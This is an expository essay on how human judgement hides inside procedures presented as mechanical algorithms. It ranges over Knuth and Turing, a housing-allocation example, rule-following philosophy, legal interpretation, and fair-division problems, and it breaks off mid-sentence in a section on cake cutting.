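# Hidden human judgement in formally specified algorithms, and how to detect it

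## What makes a procedure an algorithm, and what counts as a hidden judgement

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions for solving some type of problem, exact enough that a person or a machine can follow it without having to decide what it means. Long division is an algorithm, and so is a program that sorts names alphabetically. Public bodies write similar procedures for deciding who gets a home or a hospital bed, and economists and philosophers have written them for dividing goods fairly or choosing rationally. In some of these procedures, a step is named but has no instructions. A person fills in the answer, but the result looks as though the rules alone produced it.

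A housing office with one flat to let might work from this text:

1. For each applicant x on the list, compute need(x).
2. Give the flat to the applicant with the highest need(x).
3. If two applicants tie for the highest, toss a coin between them.

A clerk who knew nothing about housing could do nearly all of this, since going down a list, finding the largest of forty numbers and tossing a coin take no expertise. One toss cannot settle a three-way tie, but if the office wants tied applicants to have equal chances, the clerk can toss two coins, assign three of the four outcomes to the three applicants, and toss again on the fourth. The clerk cannot fix need(x) in the same way, because it is written like a mathematical function but has no definition. This becomes clear if one replaces "need" with a meaningless label such as "f17". The clerk cannot work out from the text whether a family in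 one damp room needs the flat more than a man who has slept in his car since March. The clerk has to decide, and that decision determines who gets the flat.

### What an algorithm guarantees

Donald Knuth opens *The Art of Computer Programming*, in InformIT's online text, with five features that separate an algorithm from a mere method or routine. An algorithm must stop after finitely many steps, have inputs and outputs, and use operations basic enough for someone to do exactly with pencil and paper, which Knuth calls effectiveness. It must also have definiteness, meaning that its actions are "rigorously and unambiguously specified for each case".

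The last three words of that requirement matter a great deal, as Knuth's own example shows. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest whole number that divides both m and n. It divides m by n and keeps the remainder r. If r is zero, the answer is n. Otherwise, it replaces m with n and n with r, and divides again. Starting from 119 and 544, it arrives at 17. The division step is definite only because m and n are positive integers every time the algorithm reaches it, and the algorithm's author has to check that they are. Knuth points out that people do not agree on the remainder of −8 divided by −π. Recipes fail the same requirement. "Toss lightly until mixture is crumbly" is a good instruction for a trained chef, because training supplies what the words leave out. An experienced caseworker may find need(x) just as usable, for the same reason.

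Knuth also defines this mathematically. A computational method consists of a set Q of possible states, a subset I of starting states, a subset Ω of final states, and a function f that takes each state to the next one. A run starts at a state x₀ in I and applies f repeatedly, giving x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁), and so on, until it enters Ω. An algorithm is a computational method in which every run reaches Ω in finitely many steps. Because f is a function, each state has exactly one successor. But when the clerk has reached applicant 7 and has not yet recorded a number for her, the next state could be "applicant 7, need 4" or "applicant 7, need 9", and the text does not specify which. Until someone specifies the successor, the procedure has no f, so it is not yet an algorithm by Knuth's definition.

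Logicians wanted this kind of exactness before there were electronic computers, when a "computer" was a person employed to do sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions for an "effective method". The most relevant here is that the person carrying it out needs "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity", so the answer does not depend on who does the work. The entry also notes that the informal account leaves this key condition unexplained, since it does not say what counts as insight. Alan Turing replaced the informal account with an exact one.

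*On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. The machine's configuration is its internal state together with the symbol it is reading. Turing called the machine an automatic machine if its configuration completely determines its next move at every stage, and a choice machine if the configuration sometimes leaves more than one move open. When a choice machine reaches such a point, it "cannot go on until some arbitrary choice has been made by an external operator". Turing had in mind machines for working with systems of axioms, where several inferences may be permissible at once, and he put choice machines aside for most of the paper.

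The flat procedure is a choice machine that looks like an automatic one, but Turing's method for making a choice machine automatic doesn't work for it. In an appendix, Turing takes a choice machine that can turn one formula into others, depending on the operator's choices, and converts it into an automatic machine that produces all the reachable formulae one after another. This works because every permitted move is legitimate, so the operator's choices affect only which correct results appear and when. Running the flat procedure with every possible assignment of need(x) numbers to applicants would produce, for each applicant, a run in which that applicant wins the flat. Unlike Turing's operator, who may choose arbitrarily, the clerk is supposed to assign the right numbers.

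Theorists sometimes fill such a gap with an oracle, a component they assume answers some class of questions correctly, without specifying how. This lets them study what would follow if the answers were available, but it doesn't provide a way to find them.

### A working definition

A judgement step is a step whose output the specification does not fix, so the executor must supply it. The executor is whoever or whatever carries out the procedure, such as a clerk, a conventional program or a language model. The specification includes whatever the text refers to, such as a statute or a staff manual. If an office's handbook defines need(x) as the number of nights without a roof in the past year, then need(x) is not a judgement step, even if the procedure itself does not define it. If the handbook settles only some cases, the step calls for judgement only in the rest. A hidden judgement is a judgement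 step, or a contestable human choice built into the procedure, that somebody presents as part of the mechanical working.

Many things that come from outside the text are not judgement steps. An applicant's monthly income, for example, is an ordinary input because a payslip determines it, whoever reads the payslip. The clerk may have to stop and look the figure up, but Knuth allows inputs to arrive while the algorithm is running, provided that they belong to a specified set. Formal criteria alone do not fully separate inputs from judgements. The office could add a box marked "need, 0 to 10" to its application form and treat the number as an input. Everything after that would satisfy Knuth's requirements completely, but whoever filled in the box would still have to judge the applicant's need.

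The text also leaves the result of a random draw open, but it fixes the probability of each outcome, and no outcome can be a mistake. An applicant with a low need(x) can argue that her score is wrong, whereas someone who loses a coin toss can only dispute whether the toss was fair.

Suppose the office now rewrites its opening line so that the senior housing officer rates each applicant's need from 0 to 10 and signs the rating, the clerk uses that number, and the officer's deputy rates anyone she declines to rate. The line has become a declared query, a point where the procedure openly requires an answer from a named party and specifies what happens with each reply. The officer exercises as much judgement as the clerk did before, but applicants know whose opinion determined their place on the list and whom to challenge.

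The office's procedure does not specify which function need(x) is, which is a different problem from need(x) being uncomputable. With forty applicants and one flat, any assignment of numbers to applicants is trivially computable, because a program can store the forty numbers in a table, but nothing in the procedure determines which table to use. An uncomputable function has a right answer for every input, but no single method produces them all. Turing gives the example of a sequence whose nth digit is 1 if n is the code number of a machine that goes on printing digits for ever, and 0 otherwise. Each digit has a definite value, but no machine can print the whole sequence. Knuth gives a simpler example, a step that depends on whether 4 is the largest n for which three nth powers of positive integers can add up to another nth power. The question is exact, but the step is not effective until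 somebody finds a way to answer it.

Most offices that want to solve this problem write a formula. Suppose need(x) is three points for each child plus one point for each month without a home. A family with three children, homeless for two months, scores 11. A single man who has been homeless for ten months scores 10, so the family gets the flat. At two points for each child, the family would score 8 and the man would get it. The formula is a frozen choice, meaning a judgement that the designer makes once and others then apply mechanically. Any two clerks with the same facts will reach the same number, which is an improvement on leaving need(x) undefined. But the formula still contains the designer's judgement that each child should count for three points, and that judgement becomes hidden if the office presents the 11 as a measurement of how much the family needs a home.

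### Design, encoding and execution

Judgement can enter such a procedure when someone writes it, when someone describes a real household in the symbols it takes as input, and when someone runs it.

Choosing the figure 3 is a design decision, as is the earlier decision to rank people by need at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Turing Machines* explains that many practical problems have the form "decide, for any given x, whether x has property X", and that a computer can't work on them until someone provides a computational interpretation of X. Its example is a method for deciding whether a digital source can be trusted, which first requires such an interpretation of trust. The word "need" requires one too. Defining it with other words, such as "serious" or "adequate", may only leave those words to be interpreted, and philosophers have long disputed whether rules can ever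 eliminate interpretation entirely.

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the VI-SPDAT, a family of questionnaires used to rank homeless households in North America. Over a thousand communities adopted the questionnaires. A minimally trained assessor reads out the questions (35 for single adults, 54 for families), and a fixed rubric turns the answers into a score. The rubric reflects a policy of putting the most vulnerable first. Medical triage, the paper notes, often prioritises those who would improve most with treatment, and a housing service could do the same. The two policies can rank the same pair of households in opposite orders, and adding up the points carefully doesn't settle which policy to use. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which 458 online participants chose which of two households should get the more intensive help. Their choices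 fell into two clusters, one favouring the household at greater risk of becoming homeless again and the other favouring the household at lower risk.

Encoding is easier to overlook, because it happens before the visible calculation starts. Suppose one of the family's three children is due next month. If the clerk counts the unborn child, the family scores 11 and gets the flat; otherwise it scores 8 and the flat goes to the man with 10 points. The formula works correctly in both cases. Similarly, the VI-SPDAT asks people where they sleep most frequently, and the interviewer has to record one answer even for someone who divides the week between a sister's sofa and a car. A manual can settle many such cases in advance, which turns them into frozen choices, but applicants will keep bringing cases it doesn't cover.

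When the procedure is run, the bare need(x) leaves the whole judgement to the clerk. Even a complete formula may leave some judgement to officers, for instance if the rules let them depart from the ranking "in exceptional circumstances". In homelessness services, scores often inform the allocation without determining it. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work on a period before assignments became formulaic, which found that caseworkers sometimes passed over more vulnerable households for others that stood to gain more from intensive help. In those cases the caseworkers followed one of the rival policies, although no one had adopted it in writing.

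Robin Hill, a lecturer in computer science at the University of Wyoming, draws the line between mechanism and judgement differently in a blog post for *Communications of the ACM*. She separates the algorithm as computer scientists know it, an abstract structure of instructions, from the "algorithm" in news reports that turns down loans and parole requests. She considers the abstract structure as free of prejudice as a can opener, and attributes unfairness to what people do around it, from selecting the data and programming the ranking to interpreting and applying the result. Her list is useful partly because it includes what happens after the program stops. An officer who treats the top name as a suggestion is following a different procedure from one who treats it as an order. Her comparison with a can opener is harder to accept. An instruction to award three points for each child has the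 same form as any other instruction in the program, so a reader of the code could not tell from its form that it settles a moral question. Hill counts the programmed ranking as a human contribution, which seems right, but this means that the program itself contains human judgement as well as mechanism.

### Two senses of "determined"

People who say that a procedure determines its result may mean either that running it always yields an output or that the stated criterion settles which output is correct. A procedure can have either property without the other.

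| | The criterion settles the right output | The criterion leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| **A program always returns an output** | Euclid's algorithm | A language model that the office asks for need(x) |
| **No program returns every output** | Turing's sequence about machines that print for ever | need(x) with nothing behind the name |

A language model is an easy way to get the flat procedure running. The office writes a few lines of code that send each applicant's file to the model and read back a number. Every line now executes and the clerk has nothing left to decide, but the office still has not defined need.

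Pokharel and colleagues tested something close to this with assessments of real households in St. Louis from 2021 to 2024. They told a language model that providers decide "based on household need and available resources", without defining need, and asked it to choose one of two households for scarce long-term housing. The model had to answer in a fixed template and add nothing, so it returned a choice whether or not the instructions supported one. The researchers then combined many such comparisons into full rankings, which differed between runs, between models, and from the official vulnerability scores. The rankings predicted caseworkers' actual allocations less well than those scores, which were themselves poor predictors. The better evidence that the criterion was open is the wording of the prompt, which contains nothing that could show either answer to be wrong. The disagreement between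 runs doesn't prove this by itself, since language models are also sensitive to things like the order in which the options appear.

An engineer might respond by making the model more consistent. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, offer two ways to measure whether that has worked. One looks for circles within a single run: the model puts Ann before Ben, Ben before Cal, and Cal before Ann. If T is the number of such circular triples and T_max the largest number possible for a list of that length, the coefficient of consistency is

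ζ = 1 − T / T_max.

With only three applicants, T_max is 1, so a single circle lowers ζ from 1 to 0. The other measure, Kendall's τ, compares the rankings from two runs. It is the number of pairs that both runs put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If two runs on three applicants differ only in who comes second and who comes third, τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Of the three models in the study, Llama always did best on ζ and Qwen on τ, so a model can lead on one kind of consistency but not the other.

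Neither number measures whether a ranking is right. The paper gives the example of a method that shuffles the candidates at random and then reports every comparison in line with the shuffle. Its comparisons are consistent within a run, so its ζ is a perfect 1. The shuffling would show up in its τ, because the next run would produce a different order. Ranking the applicants by surname would pass both tests, with no circles and the same order every time, but it would have nothing to do with need. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way.

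## Can a rule settle its own application?

The housing office could answer every dispute about its formula by writing another rule. The formula awards three points for each child, and the case of the unborn child showed that "child" needs a definition. The office therefore defines a child as someone already born, under 18, who lives with the applicant. That settles the pregnancy case, but then a man applies whose daughter spends alternate weeks with her mother. The office adds that a child lives wherever she slept on most nights of the past year, but the daughter spent 182 nights in each home and one on a coach. Each addition leaves fewer doubtful cases, but according to an old argument, no addition could remove the need for judgement entirely. If that were true of every procedure, even long division would depend on hidden judgement.

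### The regress

The argument runs as follows:

1. To apply a general rule to a particular case, someone has to recognise that the case falls under it.
2. Suppose that recognising this always means applying a further rule, about which cases fall under the first.
3. The further rule is general too, so someone has to recognise that the case falls under that one, which takes a third rule, and so on without end.
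4. Nobody can apply infinitely many rules before acting.
5. People do apply rules to cases.

The supposition in line 2 must therefore be false, and at least some applications of rules do not rest on a further rule. The argument is sound, but its conclusion is modest, since it allows for a handbook with fifty levels of rules. It also leaves open how people apply a rule when they have no further rule to follow. They need not be guessing or relying on taste. For example, people agree that there are three children in a room, though most could not state a rule for recognising this.

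Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) contains a short version of the regress argument. Kant uses "judgement" for the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule. He argues that logic cannot provide general rules for doing this, because applying each such rule would itself require judgement. He concludes that judgement is a talent, which people can practise but cannot be taught. A doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules and still apply them badly, because they lack the talent or experience with real cases. The regress shows that something must stop the series of rules, but it doesn't show that this must be a talent, since a drilled habit or a mechanism would also stop it.

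Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) raises the same difficulty for rules of inference. The Tortoise has Achilles write two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry in his notebook. Premise A is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and premise B is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write that down as a further premise, C, and accepts it, but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and after that premise E. Some months later, the notebook is almost full and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

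Achilles mistakenly treats the permission to infer as one more thing to believe. However many permissions he writes down, somebody still has to make the move from the premises to Z. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer is "learning to do something", and that no human activity can be summed up in explicit rules. This may well be true, but it applies equally to sorting names alphabetically and running a hospital, so it doesn't help find the steps where a different executor would produce a different result.

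### Adding and quadding

Even a simple arithmetic rule may leave its application open. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. When the teacher asks him to go on past 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and sincerely believes that he is doing the same as before. The teacher has shown him only a limited number of examples, and he can interpret any explanation of them to fit his continuation. The teaching handout *Meaning and Rule-Following* quotes Wittgenstein's statement of the paradox, that "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule".

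Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle with exact numbers in 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out in detail. Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quaddition, or "quus" for short:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

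For 55 and 55, both functions give 110. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. All of Jones's past sums fit both functions. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition, so that 125 is the answer in keeping with her past use. Her memory and skill are not in question. Jones might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting two heaps together. But the sceptic can suggest that she meant something equally odd by "count", and the regress starts again with the question of what she meant by that word.

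Kripke did not believe any of this about Jones, and he called the conclusion that nobody means anything by their words "insane and intolerable". He also did not claim to be reporting Wittgenstein faithfully. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes him describing the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke".

If the sceptic is right, every step of every procedure is a judgement step, 68 + 57 as much as need(x), so the sceptic's argument is a poor reason to distrust a housing formula in particular. Clerks with the same schooling all write 125, and if one of them writes 5, the others can show her where she went wrong. Their schooling does not produce the same agreement about whether living in a damp room is worse than living in a car. Kripke's own solution relies on this kind of agreement. He holds that people may say Jones means addition when her answers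 match the community's often enough and her mistakes look like slips in a shared method. Calling a step's output fixed therefore assumes that whoever executes it has the ordinary training in its symbols, because the written specification fixes nothing without such readers.

Wittgenstein answers the paradox by saying that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, and that this shows in what people do when they follow or break the rule. John McDowell builds on this. He thinks someone who knows how to add can do so without interpreting anything first, and that the sceptic goes wrong by assuming that whatever Jones has in mind must be interpreted before it can determine which answers are right.

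It is hard to explain how the rule then guides her. Paul Boghossian argues that being guided by a rule involves inferring from it what to do in the present case. But inferring is itself a way of following a rule, so Achilles's regress starts again. Alexander Miller replies that someone trained in a practice of following rules of that sort can accept a rule and apply it without any inference in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Miller does not think philosophy can analyse this training any further. That is slightly disappointing, but the regress had already shown that explaining rules by further rules must stop somewhere.

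### What stops the regress in a machine

It is easier to see where the regress stops in a computer. Suppose someone types Carroll's A, B and C into a file. Nothing happens to them until a program acts on the file, and a program that derives Z from them does not first look up a premise D that permits the move. Other programs may translate that program into simpler instructions, but there are finitely many such layers, and the lowest runs on circuits whose voltages change according to physical laws. Engineers build approximations to Turing's automatic machine in this way. The regress began with someone who had to recognise that a case falls under a rule, which a circuit does not have to do.

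Some philosophers would not call this rule-following. Reiland, in *Rule-Following II*, uses the term for actions in which something general seems both to guide and to constrain people. But an office that needs its points added up needs only a circuit whose behaviour matches the right rule, not guidance in that sense, and this requirement raises Kripke's problem again.

The Stanford entry describes Smith, who answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19, because she never carries. If her dispositions determined what she meant by "plus", 28 would be the correct answer. A machine that did the same could be a broken adding machine or a working cipher machine, since code clerks used to add digits without carrying on purpose. The two machines might be physically identical, but 28 would be an error only in the adding machine, because its designers meant it to carry. Kripke similarly says that whether any machine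 has malfunctioned depends on the program its designer had in mind.

Computers have a version of quaddition. A program can store a whole number in eight binary digits, which in the usual signed format run only from −128 to 127. It then computes 68 + 57 as 125, but typically computes 68 + 60 as −128. Under the housing formula, a single man who has been homeless for eleven years should score 132, but stored in eight digits his score becomes −124 and he drops to the bottom of the list. Everyone would call that a bug. If the program instead stopped counting at 24 months, that might also be a bug, or the office might have decided that two years should earn the maximum, and running the program again would not show which.

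An engineer might say that the machine is adding because, with more memory, it would go on giving correct sums. Simon Blackburn similarly argues that Jones may have a disposition to give the right sum for numbers too large for her brain, just as a glass has a disposition to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody could get it there intact. Boghossian answers that the glass would be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe, and with that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess. The engineer has an advantage over Blackburn in that she can actually install more memory, but she would install it because she already knows that the machine is supposed to add.

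David Lewis thought that addition is a better candidate than quaddition for what people mean because it is the more natural function, with no break in the middle. Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Even if one did, it would be an unreliable guide to housing policy, because officials deliberately include ceilings and cut-offs.

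The circuit also starts from a number already in memory. *Meaning and Rule-Following* describes someone who has used the word "bos" for every cow she has met, and then meets a purple one. Her past use does not settle whether the purple cow is a bos. The clerk faces a similar question in deciding whether the daughter lives with her father, and the processor cannot help because it receives only a 1 or a 0. The office could connect the program to a sensor on the father's front door and count the nights automatically. No clerk would then have to classify the daughter, but only because somebody had decided to treat the sensor's log as a record of where she lives.

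### No vehicles in the park

Courts have long faced this problem, because lawmakers must choose their words before the cases arise. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of cases where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A judge cannot settle a case in the penumbra by deduction alone, because someone must first decide whether, for example, roller skates count as vehicles. Hart thought that judges have to choose in such cases, though not arbitrarily, since they can consider what the rule is for.

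Lon Fuller replied the same year, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, with a case that ought to belong to the core. Some citizens want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Others think it would be an eyesore and cite the ban. A truck is as much a vehicle as a car is, but it is far from obvious that the ban was meant to cover this one.

Another of Fuller's examples is a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has slept in the station, although the other man is surely closer to what worried the lawmakers. Fuller thought that readers rely on a rule's purpose even in cases that seem easy to them.

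Fuller's examples show that people turn to a rule's purpose when the literal result looks silly, but it is less clear that they must do so every time they apply a word. A council that cared most about consistency could install a barrier that stays down whenever a camera reads a number plate. The barrier would consistently keep out ambulances and let in go-karts. The council would have replaced the warden's judgement with a choice fixed in advance, and Fuller would then object that it had chosen badly.

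Ronald Dworkin disagreed with Hart about what judges do in hard cases. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he cites *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statutes on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. According to Dworkin, judges treat such principles as a binding part of the law, so they are not free to choose when the statutes do not settle a case. In his example, a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol must use his judgement but can get the answer wrong, unlike a sergeant who may take any five men.

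In these terms, need(x) resembles the order to take the most experienced men, and the coin toss resembles the order to take any five. If Dworkin is right, the losing side in a hard case can complain that the judge got the law wrong, whereas on Hart's view it can complain only that the judge chose badly. This difference matters a good deal to the losing side but less to someone writing a procedure, because a clerk who has only the text of the bylaw must use judgement on either view. Even Dworkin needed an imaginary judge with superhuman abilities, whom he called Hercules, to illustrate how one would find the right answers, and the clerk cannot derive them mechanically from the text.

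### Repairing the output

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, argues that people do unnoticed work when they digitise a machine's input and repair its output. In *Humans not Instruments* (2010), he denies that people and instruments are on a par even in something as simple as a calculation.

Converting a height from inches to centimetres is a very simple calculation. An inch is exactly 2.54 centimetres, so a calculator converts 69 inches to 175.26 centimetres. On a passport form, almost everyone would round this to 175 without being told to. The height was measured to the nearest inch, so it could be anything from about 174 to 176.5 centimetres, and the .26 is meaningless. Someone cutting a steel rod to 69 inches may need to keep the .26, because rounding would leave the rod 2.6 millimetres short. The calculator does the same multiplication in both cases. A programmer could add a line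 that rounds every answer, but then somebody would have to know not to use the program for rods.

Collins also defended his view in *Keeping the Collectivity in Mind?* (Collins, Clark and Shrager, 2008), an exchange with a philosopher and a cognitive psychologist. When something goes wrong between him and his computer, he writes, "it is me who has to repair the problem". DevelopSense, a software testing site, quotes him comparing computers to replacement hearts, which do not do exactly what the originals did, so the rest of the body has to compensate.

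The philosopher Andy Clark accepts that the relationship is lopsided but denies that this excludes the computer from a person's thinking. He argues that people also have to work around failures of their own memory, and nobody infers that their memory isn't part of their mind. This seems a fair reply about minds, but it doesn't affect the point about procedures, since Clark agrees that the person does the repairing.

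Collins goes further and claims that only humans belong to the language communities in which people make knowledge. In 2008 he was confident that no foreseeable program would understand why Clark's book keeps mentioning his extra-large cat, Lolo. Collins took the mentions as a sign that Clark liked to present himself as a happy family man. Current language models can explain that sort of remark quite well, so this part of his case now looks weaker. The argument about repair still holds, though, because a language model that rounds the height to 175 is also supplying something that the conversion formula does not contain.

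Multiplying by 2.54 requires no judgement, and neither does adding up a family's points, even though both ultimately depend on applying a rule without a further rule for how to apply it. People use judgement when they decide which home to record for the daughter, choose the formula, or decide what to do with its result. An official looking for the hidden judgement in the housing list could safely skip the sums and start by asking who entered the number of children.

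## Dividing goods fairly

An instruction to divide something fairly, like the housing office's need(x), names a standard without defining it. In *The Bedrock of Fairness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines three people, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire, who meet by chance in a forest clearing, find a blueberry pie there and agree to divide it fairly. Yancy thinks this obviously means a third each. Zaire is hungry, and thinks it means half for him and a quarter for each of the others. Xannon would also like thirds, but wants to settle the dispute itself fairly, by giving everyone's wishes equal weight.

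### Averaging three opinions

Xannon's method is to average the three proposals. Two of them give Zaire 1/3 and the third gives him 1/2, so he gets

(1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2) / 3 = 14/36,

or about 39% of the pie. Xannon and Yancy get (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 3 = 11/36 each.

The arithmetic takes no judgement, but Xannon had to make several decisions before starting it. One was to count people rather than opinions. Zaire objects that there are only two opinions about fairness, and asks why Xannon's should count twice. If each opinion counted once, Zaire would get 5/12, or about 42%. He then claims that his theory is a hundred times as good as Xannon's, and weights of 100 to 1 would give him 49.8%. Xannon could answer that equal weights are fairer, but they disagree about what is fair.

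Yancy instead objects that the average counts Zaire's wishes twice. Yancy had already considered them before proposing a third for Zaire, so averaging in Zaire's own proposal rewards him for being selfish.

Xannon also has to decide which claims to count. If Zaire claims the whole pie, the average gives him 5/9 and leaves the others 2/9 each. Each proposal controls a third of the result, so anyone who only wants more pie does best by claiming all of it, whatever the others say. A commenter, Peiter, pointed out that Xannon and Yancy could protect themselves by claiming as much as Zaire does, which brings everyone back to a third. Peiter thought this might be an argument for equal shares. But it relies on everyone being equally greedy, and until they are, people who say what they really think lose pie. Xannon could refuse to count any claim above a half, but he would then have to justify that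 limit.

Even the choice of average needs to be justified. The median of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2 is 1/3, so taking medians would give everyone a third, and Zaire could not change that by claiming more. However, if all three claimed the whole pie, the proposals for each person would be 1, 0 and 0, so the median would be 0 and nobody would get any pie.

Xannon had hoped that people who disagree about the division could at least agree on how to resolve their disagreement. When that fails, Xannon wonders about an infinite series of fair ways to choose fair ways. Wittgenstein's regress stopped at people whose training led them all to apply a rule in the same way. These three people have all learned to use the word "fair", but they still apply it differently.

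### Claimants, needs and owners

Yancy wants to drop the vote and define fairness as symmetry, which here means a third each. Yancy argues that fairness cannot be a matter of agreement, because a society in which men own women as property is unfair even if no one there has yet thought to object. Equal division avoids all of Xannon's problems with weights and greedy claims, but commenters on the dialogue soon found cases in which it needs judgement too.

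The commenter Dynamically Linked asked why Zaire doesn't split himself in two, collect a quarter of the pie for each half, and merge again, which would give him the half he wanted. The same commenter suggested that Zaire might have brought a dog and claimed an equal share for it. Another, TGGP, proposed dividing the pie equally among cells, which would favour large people. All of these divisions are equal, so someone has to decide who or what counts as a claimant before a rule of equal division can settle the shares.

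Unequal need raises the separate question of what the shares should be equal in. Roland asked whether someone with a bigger body should get more, and taryneast pointed out that nobody would think it fair to give everyone on Earth the same amount of insulin. Suppose Zaire needs twice as much food as each of the others. Meeting the same proportion of everyone's need would then give him half the pie and the others a quarter each. His original proposal would therefore also be an equal division, measured by the proportion of need met instead of the amount of pie.

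Lewis Powell made the case harder by supposing that all three people have been poisoned and that the only antidote is a whole blueberry pie. Equal slices would save nobody. They would have to notice that the pie is no longer worth dividing, and decide whether equal chances of getting all of it would be fair instead.

Zaire might also show the others a label under the plate, proving that his wife baked the pie and left it there for him. Constant, another commenter, thought the baker was probably nearby and the three should leave the pie alone. The three have already made a judgement before they divide anything, by deciding that the pie is theirs.

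### Does "fair" mean equal division?

Yudkowsky returned to the pie in 2012, in *By Which It May Be Judged*. This time Zaire wants all of it, Yancy still wants thirds, and Xannon thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's ideas of fairness. The three find the pie at the same moment, on land that nobody owns, and none of them has worked for it. In this simplified case, Yudkowsky argues, "fair" refers to a definite mathematical function that splits the pie equally, giving each person a third whatever Zaire thinks.

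His argument against Xannon is that defining "fair" as whatever everyone thinks is fair is circular, like defining "fzeem" as whatever everyone thinks is fzeem. A little algebra shows how this goes wrong. Let x be Zaire's fair share. Zaire's answer is 1, Yancy's is 1/3, and Xannon's is the average of all three answers, including Xannon's own. This gives

x = (1 + 1/3 + x) / 3,

so x = 2/3. Xannon's vote simply follows the other two. If all three people thought like Xannon, the equation would be x = (x + x + x) / 3, which is true of any share at all. Somebody therefore has to contribute a standard that isn't about other people's standards. But it need not be Yancy's, because two Xannons and one Zaire would give Zaire the whole pie.

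Yudkowsky compares equal division to the axioms of arithmetic. When mathematicians assume that two different numbers never have the same successor, they are indicating which objects they want to discuss, not giving orders. People need a similar indication before they can discuss fairness.

The obvious objection is that the axioms settle the dispute only by definition. Zaire can accept that an equal division is equal and still dispute whether to make one. If Yancy calls equal division "f17" instead of "fair", it is still true that thirds are f17, but Zaire has no reason to care. Calling a division "fair" also recommends it, which the axioms don't do. Geometers can also switch between Euclid's axioms and rival ones, but the three can divide the pie only once.

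Yudkowsky partly answers this. He says he doesn't care about the word "fair", and that someone who uses it for a different function has not said anything false. People who disagree about fairness may share a standard but apply it wrongly, or they may disagree about the facts, such as how many pies there are. They may also be using one word for different standards, in which case they want different things. He does not claim that the true standard would persuade someone who doesn't follow it. He also says that fairness gets much more complicated outside his simplified case, so the commenters' examples of the dog and the label don't refute him.

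This seems to answer the charge of cheating, but it offers little help to someone writing a procedure. Nobody has written down the more complicated standard, so "divide fairly" remains a judgement step in every case that the simplification excludes. In Yudkowsky's example, a pie can save only one of three starving people. He assumes that a sophisticated standard of equity would have them draw lots, and treats an equal split as a mistake in applying that standard. He may be right, but "split into equal parts" doesn't specify whether to split the pie or the chance to survive.

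Wei Dai's reply, *Morality Isn't Logical*, argues that moral arguments cannot be checked the way mathematical proofs can. Once mathematicians have checked a proof in a consistent system, nobody can prove the opposite, whereas people regularly overturn moral arguments with other moral arguments. Even if "fair" refers to a definite function, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire have no agreed way to verify its output.

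### Cutting a cake by asking

Mathematicians have made more progress by stating exactly what they mean by a fair division and asking the claimants for whatever else they need. The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus began this work in the early 1940s, while hiding from the Nazis. According to Procaccia (2020), Steinhaus's main insight was that one can specify fairness mathematically. In the problem, people with different tastes share a cake whose parts differ, so pieces of equal size may not satisfy anyone.

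Suppose the left half of a cake is chocolate and the right half is lemon. Maya puts three-quarters of the cake's value on the chocolate, and Leo puts three-quarters on the lemon. In cut-and-choose, Maya cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally. Because she prefers chocolate, she cuts a third of the way from the left. Leo values the left piece at 1/6 and the right piece at 5/6, so he takes the right one and leaves Maya with a piece worth 1/2 to her.

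Three standard criteria apply to a division like this. If n people share a cake that each of them values at 1 in total, the division is:

- proportional if each person values their own piece at 1/n or more;
- envy-free if nobody values another person's piece above their own;
- equitable if everyone puts the same value on their own piece.

Cut-and-choose guarantees the first two whatever the two people's tastes are. Maya values both pieces at 1/2, so it doesn't matter to her which one Leo leaves, and Leo can take whichever he prefers. Neither has to trust the other. The division is not equitable, however, because Maya values her piece at 1/2 and Leo values his at 5/6.

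Brandl and Mackenzie (2025), in *Dividing a Cake for the Irrationally Entitled*, describe such methods as questions from a mediator who doesn't know anyone's tastes. Each query works as follows:

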